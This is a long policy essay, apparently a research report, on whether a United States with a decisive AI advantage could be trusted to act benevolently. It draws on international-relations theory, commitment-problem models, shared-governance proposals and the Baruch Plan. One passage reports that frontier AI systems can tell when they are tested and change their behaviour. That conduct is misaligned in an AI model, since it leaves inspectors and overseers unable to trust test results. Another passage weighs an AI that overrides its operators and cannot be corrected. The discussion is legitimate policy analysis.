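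The cost of war could also fall so far that voters hardly noticed it. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could lower the political costs of war and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. CSIS sees an opportunity in this, because replacing personnel with drones might let the United States cut its defence budget without losing combat power. Both could be right, since drones would spare American lives and taxes and thereby remove the reasons Kant thought citizens had for objecting to war. Citizens would still have moral objections, whose strength researchers have tried to measure in survey experiments. The norms account does not depend on costs, so a decisive AI lead would weaken it less, but only for the countries those norms already protect.

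Sebastian Rosato argued in 2003 that much of the peace among democracies since 1945 may be due more to American dominance of western Europe and the Americas than to democracy. If he is right, that peace supports hegemonic stability theory, but the democratic peace cannot serve as separate evidence that a dominant democracy will be gentle.

### What realists expect of unchecked power

Realists explain state behaviour mainly by the distribution of power and give little weight to forms of government. Many expect a state without equals to widen its aims. Robert Jervis, writing after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, described how this happens. A state surrounded by equals limits itself to what it can defend. Once it has no equals, it can pursue changes it had only wished for, such as friendlier governments abroad. Each success gives it something new to protect and brings it closer to new dangers. Its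 leaders may sincerely believe throughout that they are acting in self-defence or for the common good. This is a serious problem for the benevolent-hegemon premise, because a dominant United States could widen its aims in this way even if its leaders meant well.

Offensive realists go further. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that because no authority protects states from one another, and no state can be sure of another's intentions, the safest course for each is to become as powerful as possible. Complete safety would require global hegemony, which he considers almost unattainable because armies have such difficulty crossing oceans. He makes an exception for a state that could destroy its rivals with nuclear weapons and escape retaliation. A decisive AI advantage would have much the same effect. Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI and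 global hegemony in a 2019 book chapter, which Rendall and colleagues cite on the shift from anarchy to hierarchy.

A decisive AI advantage would remove the condition from which offensive realists start, because a state that already ruled the system would have no equal to fear. Mearsheimer thinks that a state dominant in its own region mostly wants to keep things as they are. A global hegemon might likewise leave others alone as long as they did not try to catch up. That is close to the limited restraint that advocates can promise, but an offensive realist would expect it from a Chinese hegemon as much as from an American one. On this theory, American democracy is no reason to think a US hegemon would be more benevolent than a Chinese one.

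The transition to hierarchy may also be violent. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States was building superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate Beijing, or disarm China and overthrow its government, at an acceptable cost. If intimidation failed, the United States would have to attack a nuclear power to establish its benevolent hegemony.

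Defensive realists offer the premise more support, because they think states expand mostly out of fear and a safe state has little reason to. CSIS applies this view to AI and recommends a strategy of restraint. In its view, the United States is already secure because of its position and nuclear weapons, and a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it threatened the American homeland. A decisive American advantage would presumably make the country safer still. But this is advice about how the United States should act, and CSIS notes that the overseas raids and threats of land grabs in the second Trump administration's first year did not follow it. The argument also undermines the case for seeking the advantage at all, since a country that is secure without overwhelming superiority does not need it for defence.

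A hegemon with a decisive advantage would still have fears. To keep that advantage, the United States would have to worry about data centres in countries it can safely ignore today.

### War with weak and defiant states

Unipolarity, a system with one great power, was for many years the closest thing to the situation that advocates have in mind. Most theorists thought it peaceful. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, disagreed, pointing out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. The usual view, he argued, wrongly assumed that the dominant state would preserve the existing order everywhere and that no state would resist it. War can come about even if the dominant state wants nothing new:

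1. With several great powers, a weak state that has quarrelled with one of them can look to another for protection. With a single great power it has no such patron.
2. It therefore tries to protect itself, above all by acquiring nuclear weapons.
3. The dominant state cannot be sure that the weapons are only for defence, and knows that it will have less power over their owner once they are ready.
4. It has a reason to attack before then, which gives the weak state a reason to hurry.

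If the dominant state wants to change the order in its own favour, it gives weaker states more reason to resist. If it withdraws from a region, it removes a constraint on wars among the states there. On this account, no American strategy brings general peace.

In *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, Terhalle (2011) replied that unipolarity is more peaceful than theorists predict, and that Monteiro overlooks the domestic politics of the states that the dominant power might want to change. William Wohlforth had argued in 1999 that a very large American lead prevents the worst wars, those between great powers over who leads. His point is compatible with Monteiro's, because unipolarity may bring fewer great-power wars but more small ones, which would be better for the world as a whole but worse for the small states involved.

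In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argues that American military dominance can last in a nuclear world but will probably produce frequent conflict. Major powers with nuclear weapons can tolerate this dominance because their survival is not in doubt. AI might take that assurance away. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, navies would have a century's worth of advances in finding the submarines that several countries rely on for retaliation. Russia and China would then be in the position of the weak states in Monteiro's theory, with no patron and a shrinking deterrent, and they could foresee this.

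American analysts are already thinking about the attack in the fourth step. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the prospect of one state's "strategic monopoly" could drive leaders to preventive action. CNAS recommends that policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI programme. In the same list, it recommends avoiding unnecessary constraints on other countries' sovereign choices. A government could find it hard to do both, since whether to build AGI is a sovereign choice.

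The wars Monteiro describes might become rarer once the US advantage was complete. In his theory, weak states fight or arm because they have some hope of holding out, and they would have none against an overwhelming opponent. Washington could get its way by threat. Peace alone is therefore not evidence of restraint, since there could be few wars even if every other government took orders from Washington. Some governments would probably still miscalculate. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so countries may disagree about who is stronger until they fight.

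### Dependence and consent

A hegemon may not need threats to make other countries depend on it. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt describe the United States and China as building AI empires. They define an empire as a state whose authority extends over large territories and many peoples without their explicit consent. They argue that frontier AI makes other countries dependent even if the leading countries form no alliances and coerce nobody. A government may run public services on a model it cannot inspect, and a company may build its products on a service whose owner could raise the price or shut it off overnight. The dependence is already lopsided. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's AI cluster computing at about 75 per cent in May 2025, against 15 per cent for China.

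In their account, the American version grew without a plan out of private investment, light regulation and improvised export controls. Advocates' assurances are mostly about American intentions, but a country can acquire the power to interfere in others' affairs without having set out to, and the next president inherits that power whatever the last one intended.

Schmidt has thus co-written two quite different accounts of AI supremacy. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that empires are threatened less by rivals than by running out of money, the consent of the governed or the loyalty of elites. Empires that relied heavily on violence tended not to last, and the most durable ones worked through informal cooperation with local elites. The conquistadors also fit this pattern, since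 Cortés took the Aztec capital with the help of many thousands of indigenous allies. The three also argue that a great power can usually manage only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare at home. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence.

This history gives the premise some support. If coercion exhausts empires, the United States would have a selfish reason to share its gains and leave local governments in charge. But superintelligence might weaken these constraints. The growth that advocates expect would ease the debt. Empires needed local elites to collect taxes, keep order and report on the public mood, but AI might do all of this for a foreign ruler.

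It is uncertain how well AI would help a hegemon control other countries. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically produce geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to apply it to particular tasks and do them more cheaply than by other means, which may not always be possible. Governing a foreign population against its will is among the hardest of these tasks, and AI could become very good at science and weapons long before it is good at that. Until then, the hegemon would still need some local cooperation, which would give other countries bargaining power.

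## Whether a promise from an unrivalled state can be believed

Other governments can foresee that the United States might no longer need them once it has a decisive advantage. When it promises peace and shared benefits before gaining that advantage, they have to ask what would make it keep the promise afterwards.

### The commitment problem

The standard account of this difficulty is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. The second is the commitment problem, which arises when a government would later gain by breaking a promise and nobody could stop it, so nobody can believe the promise.

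Fearon's main case is a state that is about to become much stronger. It may sincerely offer to be moderate, but once it is stronger it can demand more and its neighbour will have to give way. The neighbour foresees this and may attack while it still has a chance. Fearon writes that it fears the peace it will have to accept later, so it may attack even if it does not expect an invasion. In his model, neither government misjudges the other's motives or is bent on conquest. Before 1914, Russia might have wished to promise not to press so hard in the Balkans as to endanger Austria-Hungary, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making.

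In a simplified version of the model, the stronger state is worse off because it cannot bind itself to a promise. Suppose two countries divide something worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's, so the total from this year on is worth 10. A war now would give each an even chance of taking everything for good. That chance is worth 5 to the weaker country, minus, say, 1 for the losses from fighting. Next year its rival will have a decisive advantage and can take everything. The most the rival can offer today is all of this year's share, which is worth 1, against 4 from war, so the weaker country fights. If the rival could also bind itself to leave the weaker country a third in every later year, peace would be worth 4 to the weaker country as well, and it would have no reason to fight. The rival would get 6, more than it could expect from a war.

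The guaranteed shares that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested for the United States and China would be a bargain of this kind. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over prizes that seem indivisible, as supremacy may, are also commitment problems. The two states could agree on shares easily enough if the loser could trust that it would receive its own. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

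### The promise as a repeated game

Governments deal with one another again and again, and can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later. A small model shows how far this helps. In each round, the hegemon keeps its promise or breaks it. Keeping it pays 3. Breaking it pays 5 in the first round and d in every later round, where d is low if other countries can punish the hegemon and high if they cannot. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the hegemon gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the promise for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 5 + δd/(1 − δ). The promise holds if the first is at least as large as the second, which for d below 5 means

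δ ≥ 2 / (5 − d).

Suppose other countries can retaliate by arming, cutting off trade and expelling American forces, so that d is 1. A moderately patient government will then keep its word, because δ only has to be at least 0.5. If d is 2, δ must be at least two thirds. If d is 3, δ must be 1, which is impossible for any government that prefers a gain today to the same gain tomorrow. The promise therefore fails once other countries can no longer make the hegemon worse off than if it had kept its word, which happens well before it is invulnerable. When nobody can punish it at all, d is 5 and the hegemon gains 2 in every round by cheating, so no amount of patience helps. Ikenberry's strategic restraint works where d is low, because his victor expects to need goodwill later.

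The model also assumes that the injured countries can still respond. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game cannot keep the peace between them, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate. A government is in much the same position once a hegemon has overthrown it or disabled its weapons.

Pressure could still come from inside the hegemon. Suppose that voters, courts or the leaders' own consciences impose a cost k in every round in which the promise is broken. With d at 5, cheating now pays 5 − k a round and keeping faith pays 3. The promise holds again, for any δ, once k is 2 or more. In the cases between these extremes, the two kinds of pressure add up:

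k + δ(5 − d) ≥ 2.

The second term, pressure from abroad, shrinks as the American lead grows and disappears when d reaches 5. Under a decisive advantage, the benevolent-hegemon premise therefore depends entirely on restraint from inside the state.

There is some reason to think k is real. Leaders can lose political support at home if they break public commitments, and Fearon counts this among the ways of making a statement believable. But he is writing about governments trying to show that they will fight. Voters might be quicker to punish a president who backs down from a threat than one who takes too much from foreigners.

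A k of 2 is enough only because the example sets the gain from cheating at 2 a round. If superintelligence raised the gain to 20, k would have to be 20. The example also assumes that the critics can go on objecting. If the government instead used its AI to silence them after the first round, it would incur k only once, and the promise would hold only if k were at least 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 when δ is 0.9. Patience would then make the promise less believable, rather than more believable as it normally does, because a patient government gives more weight to the later rounds in which nobody can object.

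### Restraint over a century

Internal restraint has to work under every future government. If each four-year term carries an independent risk r of lasting abuse, the chance that restraint lasts a century, or 25 terms, is (1 − r)²⁵. As noted earlier, that is 78 per cent when r is 1 per cent and 28 per cent when r is 5 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would require r to be no higher than about 0.4 per cent, or one term in 240. Rendall and colleagues see the same pattern in nuclear deterrence, which people trust because it has worked so far, although it is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run.

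The assumption of independence leaves out a good deal, some of which would improve the odds. If r is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent, the chance of surviving the century is 53 per cent, compared with 47 per cent if r is known to be 3 per cent. Each term without abuse would also be evidence for the lower figure.

The risk could also change over time, and this makes a much bigger difference. If it starts at 1 per cent per term and doubles every five terms, the probability that restraint survives the century is only 19 per cent. If it halves every five terms, the probability is 91 per cent. Advocates can hope that the risk will fall as each government inherits stronger laws and habits of restraint. But a president who gets away with a limited abuse sets a precedent for the next one, and AI may gradually replace the officials and soldiers whose refusal to obey might have prevented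 an abuse.

This calculation counts only lasting abuse. Governments often reverse what their predecessors did, so r may be far lower than the overall rate of abuse. How much lower depends on whether the abuser can still lose office. A world with no dominant power would also run risks in every term, including war between great powers, so the figures alone don't show that it would be safer.

### The kind master

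According to the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, foreigners would not be free even if every American government treated them decently for a hundred years. In *Republicanism* (1997), he distinguishes interference, which is worsening people's choices through force, threats or manipulation, from domination, which is having the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that power is used. His example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave lives as he likes only because the master lets him, and he has to take care to keep the master's goodwill.

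Interference can also happen without domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. If the man asks for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with the man's choice, but on terms the man set and can change. Pettit thinks a law can be like this if the people under it control it.

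Pettit has applied the idea to relations between peoples, where it creates a serious difficulty for the premise, because even a perfectly restrained hegemon would still be a master. Governments in Jakarta or Brasília might drop a law or change a vote because Washington would dislike it, without ever receiving a threat. Someone counting American interventions would find none and conclude that the premise had held, although the count would confirm only its claim about restraint and leave its claim about self-government in doubt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) raises the same worry about Americans themselves, arguing that if nothing can effectively limit those who control a superintelligence, the best case may be "enlightened despotism".

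The obvious reply is that someone always has power over others. Small countries already live next to states that could crush them, and a world without a hegemon has many potential masters, some of them cruel. A slave would have good reason to prefer a kind master to a cruel one. The philosopher Thomas Simpson went further in 2017, arguing that enough people acting together could always overpower any individual, so nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Morgan Luck, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, has argued that even domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad.

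This reply succeeds in defending the comparative version of the premise. If either the United States or China is going to dominate everyone, what matters is how each would behave. The reply is weaker as a defence of the absolute version, because Pettit wants power to be controlled in part by the people subject to it, through laws, elections and the means to contest decisions, rather than abolished. Weak states now have a poor substitute for this control, since they can play one great power off against another or appeal to allies and international courts whose support a powerful state may want. They would lose even that if one state gained a decisive advantage, however well it behaved, though someone might reasonably accept the loss in exchange for an end to great-power war.

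### Shared control on the Intelsat model

Several writers have tried to design arrangements in which other countries would not have to rely on American goodwill. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that if the first AGI project quickly goes on to develop superintelligence, it might become the de facto government of the world. The project could then give power back to others, "but that would be the project's choice". The note therefore recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project from the start, so that the other members can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

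Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global system of communications satellites. It reports that the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock, which was exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The first agreement was temporary. Its replacement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent and ended an American company's management of the system.

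Intelsat is a good precedent for the premise. The United States had the money and technology to build the satellite system alone, and its allies had put little pressure on it to share. It shared control anyway, and later kept its promise to renegotiate even though it expected the new terms to be worse for it. But it was competing with the Soviet Union for the loyalty of developing countries, and it needed foreign governments to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. No member of Intelsat could use the satellites to conquer the others. The United States also expected its lead to shrink, and Forethought points out that a country whose dominance was growing might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for control at the start.

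Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on the precedent, though its author, William MacAskill, calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base". The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles to build into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade five other founders.

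The plan adds physical safeguards because votes cannot stop a government that sends troops into a data centre. Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and every founding country's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and nobody could unlock them without the consent of two thirds of the founders. Forethought says the switches and the encryption guard against American defection.

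These safeguards would work best early on, while the AI runs only in known places and allied engineers can still reach the kill switches. A decisive advantage would probably defeat them. Half of the computers would be on American soil, and a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it. Unless tamper-proof hardware protected the decrypted copy, an American government that seized a data centre would no longer need the other founders' parts. A superintelligence able to disable a nuclear power's forces could probably get round a kill switch. Forethought itself leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had a decisive advantage.

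The timetable has a similar weakness. The draft treaty is temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement, and permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Five years after AGI may be too late for the allies to bargain. (The Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its atomic bombs in stages, raised a similar question about who would still have power at each stage.)

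Even if the safeguards worked, they would protect the founders better than anyone else. Countries outside the project that did not build their own frontier AI would get a share of the equity and a commitment that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. But these countries would have no say in the coalition's major decisions, and the coalition could be an unrivalled power. MacAskill concedes that the membership is unjust to most of the world's population. *AGI and World Government* argues for accepting this because moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion adds only about one or two more. That may be a fair way to count how many people's values are represented, but it does not protect people in excluded countries, such as Nigeria, from the coalition.

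### Chips for Peace and benefits in advance

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a looser arrangement modelled on the Atoms for Peace programme. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting these rules, mainly by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. The threat is serious because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. O'Keefe wants the countries receiving the benefits to lead in defining them, and suggests that the allies may want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the strongest members.

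Expulsion would hurt Kenya badly, and today it would hurt the United States too. But once the United States no longer needed its allies' part of the supply chain, it could leave and lose little. In the repeated game, d would stay low for most members but rise towards 5 for the United States. O'Keefe comes close to this problem when he says the plan works best if private companies do most of the development, since governments may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than those of companies. He also relies on the most influential members, such as the United States, to detect and correct other countries' lapses, but no one in the plan is strong enough to do the same to them.

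O'Keefe worries more about defection by the recipients. A country might accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them, so he wants benefits that can withstand this. But a benefit that the giver can switch off also keeps the recipient dependent. If Kenya's hospitals run on an American model that Washington can disable, Washington can use that power to coerce Kenya as well as to guard against its defection.

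Benefits that are delivered in advance and cannot be taken back would avoid this problem. Fearon notes that a rising state can make itself less threatening by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. An American government could hand over vaccines, crop varieties, power stations or money before it had a decisive advantage. Some of these benefits would last after it gained that advantage, since a country that had learned to produce a vaccine would still know how. But the gifts would not prevent later coercion, and nonproliferation rules would forbid sharing advanced chips and model weights, the gifts most useful for resisting it.

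Ownership is a possible compromise. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that people around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI, with measures to reduce the risk of government seizure. Shareholders' rights would still depend on the courts of the company's home country, so a determined American government could take the foreigners' shares. But doing so might frighten American investors and bring lawsuits, which would increase k somewhat.

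### AI as guarantor

AI might also make an unrivalled state's promises credible. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that major powers could agree in advance to share future resources and use advanced AI as an arbiter they all trust.

An arbiter can establish that a state has broken its promise, but in the repeated game this matters only if someone acts on the finding. When d is 5, perfect detection makes no difference abroad, although it might raise k by giving American judges and voters proof.

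The promise would survive a decisive advantage if the AI that ran American weapons refused to use them for conquest. It might even become more reliable as the AI became more capable, which is true of no other arrangement considered so far. Katzke and Futerman compare such an AI to a soldier who refuses illegal orders. Its moral or constitutional principles would have to override its operators' instructions. The draft treaty for an Intelsat-type project includes a rule of this kind, under which the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person.

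Foreign governments could rely on the AI only if they knew how it would behave in situations that had never arisen, and only if the United States could not retrain it or secretly build a second one without the rule. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly, so a foreign inspector could not simply trust test results. An AI that no government can alter cannot break the treaty on a president's orders, but it is also less safe, because nobody can correct it if its designers made a mistake.

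### Keeping any lead from becoming decisive

The remaining approach is to prevent the advantage itself. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests that when AI reaches an agreed threshold, the United States should pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. A promise to pause is easier to believe than a promise about how the United States would behave after winning, because other countries could still punish it for breaking the promise to pause. But a month is very little time to negotiate an agreement that would bind the winner.

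Deterrence would not require a promise. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each great power holds back because its rivals would sabotage any attempt to monopolize superintelligence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think this can be stable only while rivals can see and attack one another's projects. Both are probably easy today, when training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but may become harder. Security would also have to keep terrorists out while still letting foreign spies in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack a nuclear power over data centres that appeared harmless, though they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

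Katzke and Futerman point out that if rivals can still deter a state after it has built superintelligence, its advantage is not decisive. Advocates of a decisive US advantage therefore cannot count deterrence as a safeguard on how the US would use it.

Katzke and Futerman would rather have the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence and verify that neither does, an agreement they argue would largely enforce itself. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a government that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This result depends on the low value of racing alone, which they set at 2 because they expect a lone racer to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. A government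 that expected to avoid these dangers and enjoy its supremacy would set that value much higher. If it chose a value above 10, it would race even against a rival it trusted completely to hold back.

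## The Baruch Plan and the offer to give up the atomic bomb

In 1946, when no other country had an atomic bomb, the US government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations agency would take control of every dangerous part of the nuclear industry and the US would then dispose of its own bombs. This is the only time a country with a monopoly on a decisive weapon has offered to hand it over to an international body, and it is probably the best historical evidence that the holder of a decisive advantage might give it up voluntarily. The plan failed, and historians still disagree about whether the offer was sincere.

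### From the joint declaration to the United Nations

The offer began on 15 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, with a statement by President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) summarised their three reasons for wanting international control: the bomb was more destructive than any earlier weapon, there was no adequate military defence against it, and no country could keep a monopoly on it. The third reason was a forecast, and if it was right, the United States would be giving up a monopoly it was going to lose anyway.

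Some American officials had hoped to use the atomic monopoly to change the Soviet Union itself. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. It reports that at the time of the first atomic test in July 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted Washington to insist on political liberalisation in Moscow before it cooperated on the bomb. By September he had decided that the Soviets would never agree. He proposed instead that they refrain from building a bomb, while the West shared the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promised not to use its own bombs. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, also came round to negotiation after he found that the bomb was not winning him concessions from the Soviets.

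Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, drew up a staged plan that November. Countries would first share basic science, then admit UN inspectors and exchange more sensitive knowledge. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes took a version of the plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 and told it to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons, with safeguards to protect countries that complied.

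### Ownership in place of inspection

Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. They finished what became the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946.

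The consultants unanimously rejected the first scheme they considered, which was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb are largely the same process, so a government could do most of the work for a bomb without breaking a simple ban. Inspectors would always be behind, because they could not look for a type of factory they had never heard of. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want such work, and Barnard and colleagues thought it would offer them a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

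The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and run every plant able to produce material for bombs. Governments and companies would do safer work under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because a country that operated its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever its intentions. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have warning and plants of their own with which to respond.

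The transfer would start with raw materials, go on to production plants and end with explosives. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway, the United States would remain in a "favorable position" because the necessary plants would still be on its territory. Acheson's committee wrote more bluntly in a covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs either when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work. It would have to stop at some stage, and the US government would decide when. More than three years later, a Soviet delegate was still quoting this letter against the Americans in the General Assembly, according to the United Nations record of the debate.

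The United States would have had to disclose some secret information in the early stages, because other countries could not judge the proposal without it. Acheson's committee estimated that this disclosure might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

### What Baruch added

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their scheme. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that vanity was one reason. He may also have wanted to limit the risk to the United States if the Soviets cheated, and to let private companies go on mining and refining uranium, as his version did. He addressed the Commission on 14 June 1946. Six days later Truman told reporters that Baruch had stated American policy at the president's direction, according to a transcript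 published by the American Presidency Project.

In the speech, which appears in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept international ownership or management of all dangerous activities, with licences and inspection for the rest. His main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure" penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto enforcement, even against itself. Baruch wanted to remove this veto in atomic cases so that no great power could protect itself after breaking the treaty.

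The veto became the main subject of dispute, although it probably mattered little. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Charter said. If they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help. Baruch's aide Hancock was unsure that Americans would be willing. In an April 1946 memorandum in the *Department of State Atomic Energy Files*, he wrote that launching an atomic attack because a foreign nation had broken the rules would strain the country's "moral fibre".

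The United States would make its concessions only after countries had agreed on an adequate system of control and put it into "effective operation". It would then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty provided, and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Baruch did not define an adequate system. He also made the whole offer subject to American constitutional processes, which meant the Senate could reject it.

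The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would give up so little in the early stages that it could abandon the process partway through while losing very little. Baruch was therefore asking the Soviets to give up a formal veto of little practical value while the United States kept a very valuable informal one.

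### Gromyko's reversed order

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all their stocks within three months. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening, reports that he also wanted two committees. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial production methods, and the other would consider how to police the ban. The United States was then the only country with stocks to destroy or industrial methods to reveal.

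| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of the world's uranium and thorium | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up after controls were working | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | International ownership or management | No international ownership |
| Inspection | From the early stages | Left to a committee |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | National laws, and Security Council action subject to the veto |

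Each side had good reason to fear the order of steps the other proposed. If the American plan had collapsed after its first stage, foreign surveyors would already have learned where Soviet uranium was and probably a good deal about Soviet atomic plants. American planners badly lacked this information, which would have been very useful for an attack on the Soviet programme, and the United States would still have had all its bombs. Wallace objected that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both before Washington decided whether to continue the game.

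If the Soviet plan had gone ahead and the talks on policing had then failed, the United States would already have destroyed the weapon it was counting on to deter a much larger Soviet army in Europe. It also could not have known whether the Soviets were secretly building a bomb. A history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, gives this imbalance in troops as the reason Washington would not give up the bomb without adequate controls.

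The two risks were not quite equal. The United States would still have had its factories and engineers, since Gromyko's treaty required the destruction of weapons, not plants. Baruch estimated that a country that seized an Authority plant might make a bomb within 12 months, so the Americans could probably have rebuilt theirs at least as fast. The Soviets could not have made a mine's location secret again once the Americans knew it. But an American government that had destroyed its bombs might have had trouble persuading the public to build them again, and a year would have been a long time to wait during a war.

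Smaller stages might have reduced these risks, but they could not have removed a difficulty that Zaidi and Dafoe consider fundamental. Stalin would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to his country's survival, and perhaps to his regime.

### Talks, tests and the vote

The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their bomb programmes during the negotiations. On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it set off another underwater. Stalin had launched the Soviet crash programme the previous August. That July, according to a newspaper report archived by Papers Past, Gromyko asked why countries should stockpile atomic weapons if they all agreed that atomic energy was only for the benefit of mankind. In August, John Hancock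 said he worried that pressure against making more bombs would build up in the United States as well. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, advised against a public debate and suggested working privately to head off the pressure.

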